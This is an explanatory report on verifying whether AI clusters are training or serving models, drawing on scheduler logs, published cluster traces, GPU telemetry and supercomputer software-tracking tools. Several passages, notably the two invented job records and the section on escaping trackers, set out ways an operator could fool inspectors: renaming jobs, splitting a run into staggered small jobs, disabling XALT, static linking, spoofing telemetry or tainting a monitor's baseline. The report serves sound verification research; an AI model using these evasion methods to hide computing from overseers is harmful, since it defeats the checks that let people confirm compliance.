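# Job scheduler logs, software stacks and declared code as evidence of what an AI cluster is running

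## What inspectors want to know and what records a cluster keeps

An AI cluster is a group of servers, each usually holding several graphics processors (GPUs), on a network fast enough for thousands of chips to work on one task. The same machines can train a new AI model, answer questions with an existing one, or simulate the weather. Some proposals for international agreements on AI would restrict large-scale training but not the other uses. Under such an agreement, the company or state that runs a cluster (the operator) would declare what the cluster has been doing, and another party (the inspector) would have to decide whether to believe the declaration. Much of the literature calls them the prover and the verifier, terms that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows from computer security.

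A total shutdown would be much easier to check than an agreement that lets owners go on serving AI assistants. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* points out that an inspector can visit a large data center and see whether it is using a lot of power and cooling. But if serving is allowed, some of the machines could be secretly training a stronger model, and the inspector can't tell by walking through the building. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think that site inspections could probably catch unauthorized training only if the chips keep some log of their activity. So the inspector needs records, and a working cluster already produces many.

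The question is now a practical one. In September 2026 Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, called for slower gains in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The same month, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The agreement falls far short of a limit on training. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo 2026) describes a small group of engineers building technology that could make a slowdown possible. The technology isn't ready. David (in Somerville) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centers down, and that verification tools would let them turn back on. Harack, Trager and colleagues,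 in *Verification for International AI Governance*, likewise judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computing now, but could after five years of serious effort.

### Training, inference and other computing

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights in steps. In the forward pass, the program feeds a batch of examples through the network layer by layer to get a prediction, then compares it with the right answer to calculate the loss, a single number that measures the error. The backward pass works back from the loss through the layers to calculate a gradient for every weight, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The optimizer step then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The simplest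 rule is $w \leftarrow w - \eta g$, where $w$ is the weight, $g$ is its gradient and $\eta$ is a small number called the learning rate. Commonly used optimizers, such as Adam, also keep two running averages for each weight. This extra data, called the optimizer state, takes up memory throughout training.

Inference is running a model whose weights stay fixed. A language model reads a prompt, computes the next token (a word or a piece of one), adds it to the text and runs again. Inference needs only the forward pass, so the server computes no gradients and keeps no optimizer state. It can hold the same weights for weeks.

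GPUs also do plenty of work unrelated to AI. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes an experiment on telling workloads apart that used simulations of bodies moving under gravity, Fourier transforms, cryptocurrency mining, 3D rendering and video processing as examples. Some of these keep a GPU as busy as training does, so a busy GPU alone is weak evidence of training.

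Training and inference leave different physical traces. Rahman and Tajdari note that a backward pass takes about twice as many arithmetic operations as a forward pass, so a training step takes roughly three times as many operations as running the model once over the same data. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the optimizer update is an especially recognizable sign of training in recordings of the current that GPUs draw. But reinforcement learning mixes training and inference in one job, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for rules as developers get more out of inference and fine-tuning.

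### One job and the records it leaves

Suppose a team wants to train a language model on 4,096 GPUs for sixty days. An engineer writes a short script that specifies the program to run and the servers it needs, in this case 512 with eight GPUs each. The engineer submits the script to the job scheduler, the program that shares a cluster among its users. Many research clusters use Slurm for this, and many commercial ones use Kubernetes. The scheduler holds the request, now called a job, in a queue until enough servers are free, then starts it. Slurm's accounting database records the user, the job's name, the servers, the start and end times, and whether the program finished or crashed. Anyone can use that entry to calculate the job's size in GPU-hours, the usual unit of cluster accounting. Here it is 4,096 × 24 × 60, or about 5.9 million.

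This number limits how large the job can have been. An Nvidia H100, a common data-center GPU, can do about $10^{15}$ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic usual for training. If the program achieves 40% of that, the whole job comes to about $8.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful models of 2024 at around $10^{25}$. The entry therefore describes a job large enough to have produced something close to a 2024 frontier model, but it doesn't show that the job did so. The engineer can type any name for the job, and the entry could look the same if the servers had spent the sixty days answering users' questions.

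On each server, the job usually starts inside a container, a package that holds the program and the libraries it needs. The server fetches the package from a registry, which can log the request. The package's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the package changes, identifies the version. A container built around vLLM, a program for serving language models, suggests inference but doesn't prove it, because a job can load other code from disk once it is running.

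Inside the container, a framework such as PyTorch or JAX turns the engineer's description of the model into operations for the GPU. This stage produces much more detailed records. A training program normally takes its settings from a configuration file (batch size, learning rate, how to split the model across GPUs) and prints the loss every few steps. An inspector would expect a real training run to leave a long log in which the loss falls quickly, then slowly, with occasional spikes and restarts. But such a log could be faked, because it is a text file and the program's author controls what the program prints.

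The framework sends work to the GPU as kernels, each a single program such as one matrix multiplication. A training step for a large model launches thousands of kernels, and clusters don't normally keep a list of them. To get a list, an engineer has to run a profiler, which can slow the work considerably. Rahman and Tajdari cite an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300% for Nsight Compute, a profiler that reads detailed counters for each kernel, so an hour of work would take 13 to 54 hours.

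Telemetry is far less burdensome to collect. Nvidia's management library, NVML, reports a GPU's power draw, temperature, memory in use and six other basic readings, and Rahman and Tajdari sampled all nine once a second without measurably slowing the job. At that rate, the sixty-day run would produce about 190 billion readings, none of which would contain any code or training data.

Finally, the storage system records each file's size, owner and time of writing. A training program periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and often the optimizer state, so that a crash doesn't lose the whole run. A serving job reads its weights at the start and then mostly writes request logs, while a simulation writes its results.

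Engineers keep these records for billing, finding faults and sharing machines fairly, not for convincing a suspicious foreign government, and they delete many of them when the disks fill up. The records' main strength as evidence is that they should agree with each other. If the scheduler shows 512 servers starting at noon, the registry should show them fetching a container around then, the power readings should rise soon after, and the first checkpoint should come after all of these.

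### Declared work and undeclared work

An inspector who has all these records still has to establish both that the declared work was what the operator says it was and that no undeclared work took place. Baker and colleagues base their framework on these two tasks and subdivide each one, as the sixty-day job illustrates.

- The operator declares the job as inference when it was training. The declaration is false.
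- The operator declares the job truthfully, but the job breaks a rule (it used prohibited biological data, say), and the operator hopes that the inspector won't notice.
- The operator runs the job on a declared cluster and leaves it out of the declaration.
- The operator runs the job in a data center that the inspector doesn't know exists.

Records from a known cluster are almost useless in the last case, where the inspector depends on methods like those Wasil and colleagues survey, such as satellite images, customs data and whistleblowers. Software records can help in the other three cases, and they are most useful for supporting positive claims. Code, settings, a loss curve and a series of checkpoints can together make a good case that a particular job trained a particular model. It is much harder to show that nothing else ran, because a log with no suspicious entries looks the same whether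 nothing suspicious happened or somebody removed the entries. To support that claim, the inspector needs to know that the records are complete, meaning that they cover all the computing done. One way to test this is compute accounting, which compares the declared work with what the chips could have done in the time.

Baker and colleagues argue that a scheme is only about as strong as its weakest part, since an operator who wants to cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of discovery. However, they note that small violations of several kinds could add up to a large one. Their argument implies that better proof about declared jobs adds very little if an operator can start a job without the scheduler.

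In the declarations they have in mind, an operator would hand over much more than a list of jobs, including model weights, training code, training and usage data, and anything else the checks require, such as intermediate results or figures on hardware use. Special technology would keep the contents confidential. The requirement to declare would apply only to large-scale computing, which they define loosely as thousands of high-end AI chips working for multiple months. They say that checks below that scale would extend to smaller clusters and even consumer hardware, and that sampling methods would struggle to tell a small violation from statistical noise.

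### Tenants and operators

How much a record is worth depends on who could have changed it. One of the two kinds of evader that Rahman and Tajdari distinguish is a cloud tenant, who rents GPUs from a provider and tries to pass training off as something else. The tenant controls the software inside the rented machines, and so chooses the job's name, the container, the framework and everything the program prints. The provider controls the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides a physical machine among customers) and the hardware, so the tenant can't rewrite the provider's billing records or its power readings from the host. The more promising trick for a tenant is to split one training run across several providers so that no single part reaches a reporting threshold, which Rahman and Tajdari call compute structuring. Spotting it depends on each provider being able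 to tell that its own part is training.

A hardware operator is harder to check because it controls the whole software stack, including the scheduler. It can edit the accounting database, alter the logs or replace the driver that reports power. Gargiulo notes that an operator can also spoof NVML readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari's method assumes hardware that guarantees the operator cannot switch off the counters, alter them or feed invented readings to the monitor. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that current GPUs offer little trustworthy telemetry and that a well-resourced adversary can modify or virtualize the GPUs.

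For an agreement between states, the operator is the most important case, because a government may be able to pressure the cloud providers in its territory. A provider's honest records about its tenants would still help establish who was to blame. Baker and colleagues suggest that a provider or host government could reasonably be expected to notice a violation sooner than an international inspector, so failure to report one would be a sign of complicity.

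### Three questions for every record

It makes sense to ask the same questions about each kind of record, beginning with how hard it is to falsify. That depends on who writes it, whether they can rewrite it later, and how much work a convincing fake would take. Changing a job's name takes seconds, while faking sixty days of mutually consistent logs, telemetry and checkpoints is much more work, though an operator with full control has time to do it. Remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of the software it has loaded, is one attempt to make falsification harder.

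The most informative records are often the ones that operators will least want to show. A list of jobs and GPU-hours reveals something about a company's plans. Training code and weights are the company's main assets, so Baker and colleagues rate declarations about how computing is used as much more sensitive than declarations about who owns it. Harack and colleagues describe the same difficulty between states, where the openness needed to show compliance may make a state less secure.

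Ideally, inspectors would confirm the record with something the operator doesn't control, and an outside sensor is the obvious candidate. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that learns the patterns that permitted, declared work produces in the current flowing to a GPU and raises an alarm when the current stops matching them. This check still depends on the operator's honesty while the monitor is recording its examples of declared work. If the operator runs training during that period, the monitor can later miss hidden training and give no sign that anything is wrong.

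## Scheduler records from working GPU clusters

Scheduler records are probably the easiest evidence for an inspector to get. Each job has a row in a table, and some fields in that row prove much more than others. The user types some of them when submitting the job, and the scheduler fills in others from its own actions, such as the time it started the program.

Slurm and Kubernetes have different terms for much the same facts. Kubernetes runs programs in pods, each a small group of containers on one server. A team that wants a service to stay up creates a deployment, which is an instruction to keep a certain number of identical pods running. A namespace is a named division of the cluster, often for one team.

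| Field | In Slurm | In Kubernetes | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | User | Namespace (an audit log, if the operator keeps one, holds the login) | The system, from the login |
| Project | Account | Namespace or label | The user, from a list that administrators allow |
| Name | Job name | Name and labels of the job or deployment | The user types it |
| Program | Command and working directory | Container image and command | The user types it |
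| Size requested | GPUs requested | GPU request for each pod | The user types it |
| Priority | Priority or quality of service | Priority class | The user asks, within set limits |
| Machines | List of nodes (servers) and GPUs allocated | Node that each pod runs on | The scheduler assigns them |
| Times | Submission, start, end | Creation, start and finish of each pod | The system clock |
| Outcome | State and exit code | Pod phase, exit code, restart count | The system, partly from what the program returns |

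Kubernetes mainly tracks what is running now. When someone deletes a pod, its entry disappears, so a history exists only if the operator has been copying entries to a separate database.

Some values in the outcome field are easier for a user to fake than others. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) explains that Slurm marks a job as FAILED when the program returns a non-zero exit code. The program's author chooses that code. NODE_FAIL would be harder to fake, because Slurm assigns it when a server stops responding.

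Even the fields that the system measures show only which GPUs a job held and for how long, not whether the GPUs did anything. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, examined 40.1 million job executions from an Alibaba cluster and found that 52.7% never became ready, meaning the program was never able to start work. The machines had enough GPUs in all but one case. The upper limit that GPU-hours set on a job's computing can therefore be far above what the job did.

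### Six published traces

Researchers who design schedulers need realistic job histories for testing, so several companies have released their own, with identities removed. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) describes the earliest in wide use, which comes from Philly, a Microsoft service for training models. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) covers Helios, a data center of the Chinese company SenseTime, using records taken straight from Slurm's accounting command. *MLaaS in the Wild* (Weng, Xiao and colleagues) covers PAI, an Alibaba platform.

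Those three predate the boom in large language models, and their typical job is a small vision or recommendation model. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) is closer to the work that an agreement would restrict. It covers two clusters at Acme, a data center where Shanghai AI Laboratory builds language models. Kokolis and colleagues' study covers two Meta research clusters, RSC-1 and RSC-2. Li, Yang and colleagues published the newest and by far the largest trace, from Alibaba Serverless Infrastructure (ASI), in *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (July 2026).

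| Cluster | Period | Jobs | GPUs | Work covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philly | October–December 2017 | 96,260 | 2,490 | Training only |
| Helios | April–September 2020 | 3.36 million (1.58 million on GPUs) | 6,416 | Mostly training, with some inference and data preparation |
| PAI | Two months of 2020 | 1.26 million | 6,742 | Training and serving |
| Acme | March–August 2023 | 1.09 million | 4,704 | Language model development, no serving |
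| RSC-1 and RSC-2 | 11 months of 2023–24 | 4 million | About 24,000 | Research, mostly training |
| ASI | Six months of 2025 | 14 million | 155,410 | Training, inference and development |

None of them shows a current frontier training run. Even ASI leaves out the pretraining of Alibaba's largest models, which typically happens on dedicated clusters. (Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training a language model.)

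### How kinds of work differ in the records

Job size is the best way to distinguish types of work. In Kalos, the newer of the two Acme clusters, pretraining made up 3.2% of jobs but 94.0% of GPU time. Evaluation jobs, which run test questions through a model and so count as inference, made up 92.9% of jobs but only 0.8% of GPU time. Pretraining jobs often requested more than 100 GPUs, while evaluation jobs typically requested fewer than four. An inspector at Kalos could have ignored every job below 256 GPUs and still covered more than 96% of the GPU time.

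A size cutoff works less well on other clusters. At Meta, jobs of 256 GPUs or more took over 66% of the GPU time on RSC-1 and 52% on RSC-2. On PAI, single-GPU jobs took more than 68% of the GPU time, so a cutoff that suits a language model laboratory would miss most of the work on a mixed commercial cluster.

An outsider may also be unable to tell from the ASI data how big a job was. Li and colleagues explain that each job has one or more tasks, each running as one or more pods, and they mention a single job that held more than 2,000 GPUs at once. But in the released summary of executions, Zhang and Liao found that 78.42% of the rows are requests for one GPU and only 0.73% are for more than eight. Since nearly every row fits on one machine, a job spread over hundreds of servers must appear as hundreds of rows. The job identifier, which should link those rows, is empty in 89.0% of the rows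 Zhang and Liao used, and the summary has no time column to group them by either. The job boundaries were lost through ordinary record-keeping, not deliberate concealment.

A job's duration is a limited guide to what kind of job it is. Pretraining jobs at Acme ran longest, but their median duration was within a factor of ten of the medians for other kinds of job, and fewer than 5% of all jobs lasted more than a day. The typical GPU job there took two minutes. Frequent failures split a long training run into short log entries. Duration cutoffs also go out of date, since the average job on Philly in 2017 lasted 12.8 times as long as the average at Acme six years later.

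Some of that difference comes from how each system counts jobs. Philly's scheduler retried a failed job automatically and logged all the attempts as one job. When Hu and colleagues counted each attempt separately, the average duration fell from 28,329 seconds to 17,398. The longest job in that trace took about 60 days over three attempts, and the successful attempt took about 25 days.

A job on Meta's clusters can last at most seven days, so a training run of several weeks appears as several jobs. If a health check stops a job because of a hardware fault, Slurm puts it back in the queue under the same job number, but other parts of the same training run may have different numbers. Kokolis and colleagues call the whole set a "job run", and had to group jobs into runs before they could measure how efficiently the training went.

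Restarts are still one of the more useful signs, because they depend on size in a predictable way. In synchronized training every server has to finish a step before any can start the next, so one broken server stops them all. If each server fails at a rate of $r$ per day, a job on $N$ servers should run for about

$$\text{MTTF} = \frac{1}{N r}$$

days between failures (MTTF stands for mean time to failure). The rate on RSC-1 was 6.50 failures per thousand server-days. For the 512 servers of a 4,096-GPU job, this gives 3.3 failures a day, or one every seven hours. At RSC-2's lower rate of 2.34 it would be 1.2 a day. Kokolis and colleagues found that the formula matched the failures they observed for jobs above 32 GPUs. Hardware faults ended only 0.2% of the jobs on RSC-1, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of the GPU time. An inspector could therefore be suspicious of a supposed two-month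 training run with only two or three interruptions. The test is a loose one, though, because RSC-1's own rate moved between about 2.5 and 17.5 over the year, and an operator with better hardware might beat both figures.

A job's final state can mislead an inspector who reads it literally. On Helios, fewer than a quarter of the jobs with 64 or more GPUs ended as completed, and users cancelled roughly 70%. Many of the cancelled jobs had served their purpose, because users stop training once the model is good enough or once they can tell it won't be.

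A job's priority helps to identify offline inference, but it barely distinguishes training from serving users, which is the distinction an agreement would most need. At ASI, 99.6% of online inference jobs (those that answer users directly) and 94.1% of training jobs ran at high priority. Only 1.4% of offline inference jobs did, because work such as a batch of evaluations can wait. Acme's operators likewise reserved most of their GPUs for pretraining and let evaluation jobs use the rest.

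### Where the labels come from

All these comparisons depend on someone having classified each job by the kind of work it did. At Acme, the researchers classified jobs using the division that submitted them and details such as the job's name. At ASI, users supplied the job type and model type. The finding that pretraining takes 94.0% of the GPU time on Kalos therefore depends partly on which jobs people had called pretraining.

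Job names are informative when users are honest. Hu and colleagues built a scheduler that predicts how much GPU time a new job will need from its name, user, size and submission time. It looks for earlier jobs by the same user with similarly spelled names, since people tend to reuse a name with a small change. The scheduler cut the average time to finish a job by a factor of up to 6.5. However, it only predicts how long a job will take, which is easier than establishing what the job does.

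More recent work also tends to use the labels without testing them. Zhang and Liao trained a model to predict from nine fields whether an ASI job would become ready. It scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. With only the job type, model type, generative AI flag and priority, it scored 0.62, so the labels have only a modest connection to what happened on the machines.

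The MIT SuperCloud project could label its jobs more reliably because the researchers ran them themselves. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) contains a research cluster's scheduler log, processor and GPU readings, and file activity. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) then turned 3,430 jobs that trained known neural networks for vision, language and graph data into a public contest. Contestants must identify which of 26 network designs a GPU was training from about 60 seconds of its readings.

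Each sample has 540 readings from each of seven sensors, which report power, two temperatures, utilization and memory use. Tang and colleagues' most accurate baseline rescales the readings, arranges them as a matrix $M$ with 540 rows and seven columns, and computes $M^\top M$, which measures how strongly each pair of sensors moves together. The result has only 28 distinct numbers, which go to a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. It identified the correct network for 93.02% of samples from the middle of a job but only 81.80% of samples from the first 60 seconds, possibly because most programs begin by loading data in much the same way.

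This is an impressive score for 26 classes, but it is weak evidence about scheduler records, because the classifier doesn't use them. Rahman and Tajdari cite the contest as evidence that a classifier can tell machine learning from other work when nobody is disguising it, but the contest can't test this because its labelled jobs include no computing unrelated to AI. They also include no inference. The score may be somewhat inflated as well. The roughly 18,000 samples come from only 3,430 jobs, so if samples from the same job were in both the training and test data, the classifier was tested partly on jobs it had trained on.

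The larger limitation of every trace in this section is that the people whose jobs it records had no reason to deceive an inspector. They chose names that would help them find their own work again, and they requested the number of GPUs the program needed. The traces can therefore be used to measure how well honest records distinguish kinds of workload, but not how often a dishonest record would pass inspection.

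### Two job records

Two invented records show the difference this makes. Record A covers the sixty-day training run on 4,096 GPUs, this time with Meta's seven-day limit and failures at RSC-1's rate. Record B covers an elastic deployment that serves a chat assistant, adding pods when more people use it and removing them at night.

| | Record A (Slurm) | Record B (Kubernetes) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | llm-base-v4 | chat-prod |
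| Program | train.sh | Container built around vLLM |
| Servers, with eight GPUs each | 512 throughout | 60 at 4 a.m., rising to 160 at 3 p.m. |
| Entries over sixty days | Nine job numbers | One deployment, about 6,000 pods |
| Hardware failures | About 190, each stopping all 512 servers | About 40, each stopping one server |
| Final state | Cancelled by user | Still running |
| GPU-hours | 5.6 million | 1.3 million |

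If both operators are honest, an inspector can learn a lot about the work without reading the names. In Record A, 512 servers start and stop together, and a fault in one halts the rest, as happens when a single tightly coupled program runs across all of them. Very few kinds of work need 4,096 GPUs in this way for two months. Pretraining is the obvious candidate, though a large physics simulation that saves its progress could leave the same record. In Record B, the servers start and stop separately and a fault stops only one of them, as one would expect from many copies of a model answering separate requests. The daily rhythm adds only a little support for this reading, because Li and colleagues found that requests for training GPUs at ASI also rise during the day.

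If the operator of Record A wants to hide the training run, the easiest change is to call the job "ocean-ensemble" and rename the script. The size, times and failures stay the same, so the inspector still sees one huge coupled program, but loses the only fields that showed it was training.

Changing the job boundaries does more damage to the records' value as evidence. The engineer can submit 512 separate jobs of eight GPUs each, under several users' accounts, and have the programs find each other over the network. Each entry then covers no more than one server and resembles the small jobs that fill every published trace. Jobs that all started at the same time, or all stopped at once because of a single fault, would reveal the scheme, so the engineer staggers the start times and writes the training code to carry on when a server drops out. This takes some skill and probably slows training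 somewhat. It doesn't require tampering with Slurm's database, so a tenant renting the servers could do it as easily as the operator.

Record B can mislead in the same way. Its 160 pods at the afternoon peak amount to 1,280 GPUs, and no field in the record shows whether the pods are exchanging gradients. A training program could run inside a deployment called "chat-prod" and add and remove pods on schedule. An honest team can also produce a misleading record. If it reserves a fixed block of 110 servers and runs its chat assistant inside one long Slurm job, the record will look a lot like training.

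The total is much harder to disguise, because renaming or splitting jobs doesn't change the sum of GPUs multiplied by hours, as long as the allocations and times are genuine. The two records total 6.9 million GPU-hours. If the operator can support a claim of inference for only 1.3 million of them, the inspector can ask for code, checkpoints or power readings that cover the unexplained 5.6 million. However, the total leaves out any program launched outside the scheduler.

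## How supercomputing centers track the software their users run

Job names are no more reliable on public supercomputers than on AI clusters, and the centers that run public supercomputers have spent more than fifteen years finding better ways to learn which programs are running. They mostly want this information to decide what software to support, what hardware to buy next and what to tell their funding agencies. Some also check whether a project is using its computing time for the purpose it applied for, much as an inspector would check an AI cluster against its operator's declaration.

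A research group that wants time on a large public machine typically has to write a proposal describing the scientific problem, the programs it will run and the number of node-hours it needs (a node-hour is one server for one hour). If the center approves, the project gets an allocation, a budget of node-hours that its jobs use up. Peisert (2010) suggested testing whether the code a user runs is consistent with the user's stated reason for requesting the allocation.

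Centers often rely instead on how a project described its work in its proposal. Jones, White and colleagues (2017), in *Workload Analysis of Blue Waters*, studied a supercomputer at the University of Illinois that served about 120 to 130 projects at a time. They took each job's field of science from the project's allocation, so a physics project that used its computing time for something else would still have appeared as physics in their charts.

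### Stamping a program when the user builds it

Robinson and Stringfellow's *Recent enhancements to the Automatic Library Tracking Database infrastructure* explains why the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre gave up on two simpler methods of tracking software. One was surveying users, which is unreliable because users often don't know which software libraries their programs contain. The other was logging modules, the packages that users load to set up their working environment. These logs are misleading because many users load modules they never use, and others use software without loading its module.

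*The Automatic Library Tracking Database* (2010) presents ALTD, a tool that Fahey, Jones and Hadri designed to record which libraries go into each program. ALTD relies on two steps that nearly every supercomputer user goes through, building a program and launching it. In the first step, a compiler translates the source code into pieces of machine code, and a linker joins these to libraries of ready-made routines. In the second, the user starts the program on many servers with a job launcher. ALTD adds wrappers for the linker and the launcher, which are scripts that have the same names as the real commands and do some extra work before calling them.

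Zhao's *Automatic Library Tracking Database at NERSC* describes the version of ALTD at a US national center in Berkeley. The following example shows how ALTD works when a chemist builds a simulation program there and runs it the next day.

1. The chemist's compiler calls the linker and gets the wrapper. The wrapper generates a unique ID and has the real linker add a small section to the program, containing the ID, the name of the machine and the year.
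2. The wrapper saves the chemist's user name and the list of linked libraries under that ID.
3. When the chemist starts the program, the launcher's wrapper reads the ID out of the file and saves it with the user name, the date and the scheduler's job number.
4. The real launcher starts the program. Every five minutes, a separate script copies the saved entries into a database.

Renaming the program doesn't break the connection, because the ID is inside the file. The job number then lets the center join the list of libraries to the scheduler's record of servers and hours. The launcher's wrapper can also run other scripts. The Berkeley center used one to copy the input files of VASP, a materials science program that used more of its computing time than any other. Unlike a list of libraries, input files show which calculation the program did.

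Fahey, McLay and Agrawal explain in *XALT Design and Installation Manual* that XALT, the successor to ALTD, records a program's libraries when the user builds it and again when it starts. It does both because many programs are dynamically linked, meaning that they load their libraries from disk at each start and may get a newer version than the one they were built with. XALT also computes a hash of each library file, so a center can tell if the file has changed. The manual mentions that this could reveal a hacked security library. XALT also saves the environment variables, the settings in force when the program started.

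The first version of XALT still needed a wrapper for every launcher, and these were "a nightmare" to get right (McLay, Fahey and Budiardja, *XALT*, 2017). Version 2 replaces the wrappers with LD_PRELOAD, a Linux setting that makes each dynamically linked program load an extra library when it starts. This library runs a little code before and after the program's main function. According to the XALT documentation, this adds less than 0.01 seconds to each recorded run.

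McLay (2016) estimated in *XALT* that a large center could generate hundreds of gigabytes of these records a year. In one database, the table linking runs to their environment variables reached 2.1 billion rows, so the developers cut the number of variables kept per job from about 250 to between 20 and 30.

ALTD and XALT record what a program is made of. To measure how it uses the machine, centers run tools such as TACC Stats, from the Texas Advanced Computing Center, which samples processor counters, memory use and network traffic on the servers that a job occupies. Open XDMoD combines measurements like these with the scheduler's accounting records and the software records, so staff can look up all of this information about a job in one place.

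### How much of the work the records cover

Jones and colleagues used Open XDMoD to study about 4.5 million jobs that ran on Blue Waters between April 2013 and September 2016. Processing the 95 terabytes of raw records took more than 35,000 node-hours on Blue Waters itself. They were unusually open about what was missing.

| Record | Period | Share of node-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Program name that Open XDMoD could categorize | 2013–16 | Over 90% |
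| ALTD, complete library list | 2014–15 | 51% |
| ALTD, incomplete library list | 2014–15 | 31% |
| XALT | From November 2015 | 4% |

The figure for program names is less informative than it looks because it includes some very broad categories. Every Python script counted as "python", and all proprietary commercial programs counted as "INDUSTRY". Some jobs also started a general-purpose launcher, which hid the name of the program they actually ran.

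The incomplete library lists could badly mislead an inspector who took a missing library as proof that a program didn't use it. ALTD kept only the first 4 kilobytes of the command that linked each program, and the libraries usually come at the end of that command. NAMD, a molecular simulation program, was the most heavily used program on the machine, with about 18% of its recognized use. It relies on a library for Fourier transforms, but 85% of NAMD jobs had an incomplete list that didn't show one, and only 0.004% had a complete list that did.

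The performance data had gaps as well. GPU readings were missing for several months in the middle of 2015, and until January 2016 a bug made the collector undercount file traffic. All of this happened at a well-funded center whose staff wanted the records to be complete. An inspector would therefore have to expect gaps even from honest operators, and a dishonest operator could believably explain away missing records as the same kind of fault.

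Even incomplete records can show that some users aren't using a machine as intended. The Swiss center's Tödi system was mainly for developing GPU programs. Robinson and Stringfellow searched its ALTD database for the two libraries that would show a program used the GPUs through CUDA or OpenCL, and found that 35 of the 153 users who had built programs there had never linked either one.

They also found that only about 22% of jobs on Tödi ran dynamically linked programs. Loading the GPU toolkit switched on dynamic linking, so at most about 22% of jobs could have used the GPUs. Such a limit would be very useful to an inspector, who could calculate it without reading anyone's code. But it depends on users keeping the default linking method, and a user who knew about the test could have chosen another.

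### How programs escape the trackers

The easiest way to avoid XALT is to turn it off. According to the XALT documentation, tracking happens only if a variable is set to "yes" and LD_PRELOAD points to the tracking library. Users can normally change both settings in their own sessions. The manual also includes sample help text for users that suggests unloading XALT if it causes problems. Being easy to turn off suits a tool whose designers' first rule was never to interfere with anyone's work, but it would not suit an inspection system.

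A user who leaves the settings alone can still avoid a record by running a statically linked program, which contains copies of its libraries and loads none when it starts. LD_PRELOAD has no effect on such a program, so XALT tracks it only if the user built it with XALT's linker wrapper. A user could avoid the wrapper by building the program on another machine and copying it over. Static linking was the norm on some older systems. In 2013, Robinson and Stringfellow found it in 95% of jobs on the Swiss center's main machine and 98% on its newest.

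When McLay and colleagues presented XALT 2 in 2017, it also recorded only the first task of each parallel job. If a job ran one program as its first task and a different program as all the others, only the first program would appear in the database.

Containers and Python are the main obstacles to using these tools on an AI cluster, where a typical training program is a Python script inside a container. XALT can track programs inside Singularity containers, which are common at research centers, and can record which packages a Python script imports. However, the sample configuration in XALT's documentation comments out the lines that enable these features, along with the line for tracking GPU use. A center that copied the sample unchanged would learn little about AI work except that someone had started Python.

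Turning on all the tracking features would help somewhat. A record that a program imported PyTorch would distinguish most AI work from a traditional physics simulation, but it wouldn't distinguish training from inference, because programs for both import it.

### Recognizing a program without trusting its name

Since users can rename programs and avoid the trackers, several research groups have tried to identify programs by their behavior. Peisert's method uses the pattern of messages between a parallel program's processes. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks, and each process mostly exchanges data with the processes handling neighboring blocks. In a large Fourier transform, every process sends data to every other process. These patterns come from the algorithm, so renaming the program doesn't change them.

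Whalen, Peisert and Bishop (2012) developed this idea using hundreds of gigabytes of communication logs from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Their classifier, which they describe in *Multiclass classification of distributed memory parallel computations*, achieved an F1 score of 90% over 29 classes of program. The F1 score combines precision $P$ (of the runs that the classifier labels as a given program, the share that really are that program) and recall $R$ (of the program's real runs, the share that the classifier finds):

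$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Taxonomist, another classifier, uses monitoring data such as processor and memory readings. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories report an F-score above 95% on the Volta machine, in a test that included benchmark programs, cryptocurrency miners and normal use. Taxonomist needed 721 different measurements covering the whole run. Jakobsche, Lachiche and colleagues (2021), in *An Execution Fingerprint Dictionary for HPC Application Recognition*, got a similar score with one measurement and the first two minutes of the run. They averaged a program's number of mapped memory pages over seconds 60 to 120, rounded the result and looked it up in a table. In their example, an average of 6,000 indicates the FT benchmark and 6,100 indicates MG.

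The test covered only 11 programs, and the method did worse on programs or input sizes that were missing from the table. The method would also be easy to fool, because a user who knew which number the center was checking could probably change it by having the program map memory it didn't need.

Other researchers examine the program file using a fuzzy hash. Unlike an ordinary hash, it can show that one program is a modified version of another, because a small change to the file changes the hash only a little. The hashing software cuts the file into chunks at points that depend on the content, hashes each chunk and joins the results into a string. It can then score the similarity of two files from 0 to 100 by counting the edits needed to turn one string into the other.

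Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024), in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, tested a classifier based on fuzzy hashes on 5,333 program files from 92 scientific applications at the University of Basel, and its average F1 score was 90%. The most relevant result for an inspector concerns the 852 files from applications that were not in the training data. The classifier correctly labelled 75% of these as unknown and misidentified the rest as applications it had been trained on. Some of these roughly 210 mistakes, but at most 36, came from an application that the center had installed under two spellings of its name.

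The symbol table, a list of function and variable names inside the file, had 79% of the weight in the classifier's decisions. Programs run without this list, and a standard command removes it. Jakobsche and Ciorba acknowledge that their method doesn't work on files without a symbol table or on Python scripts.

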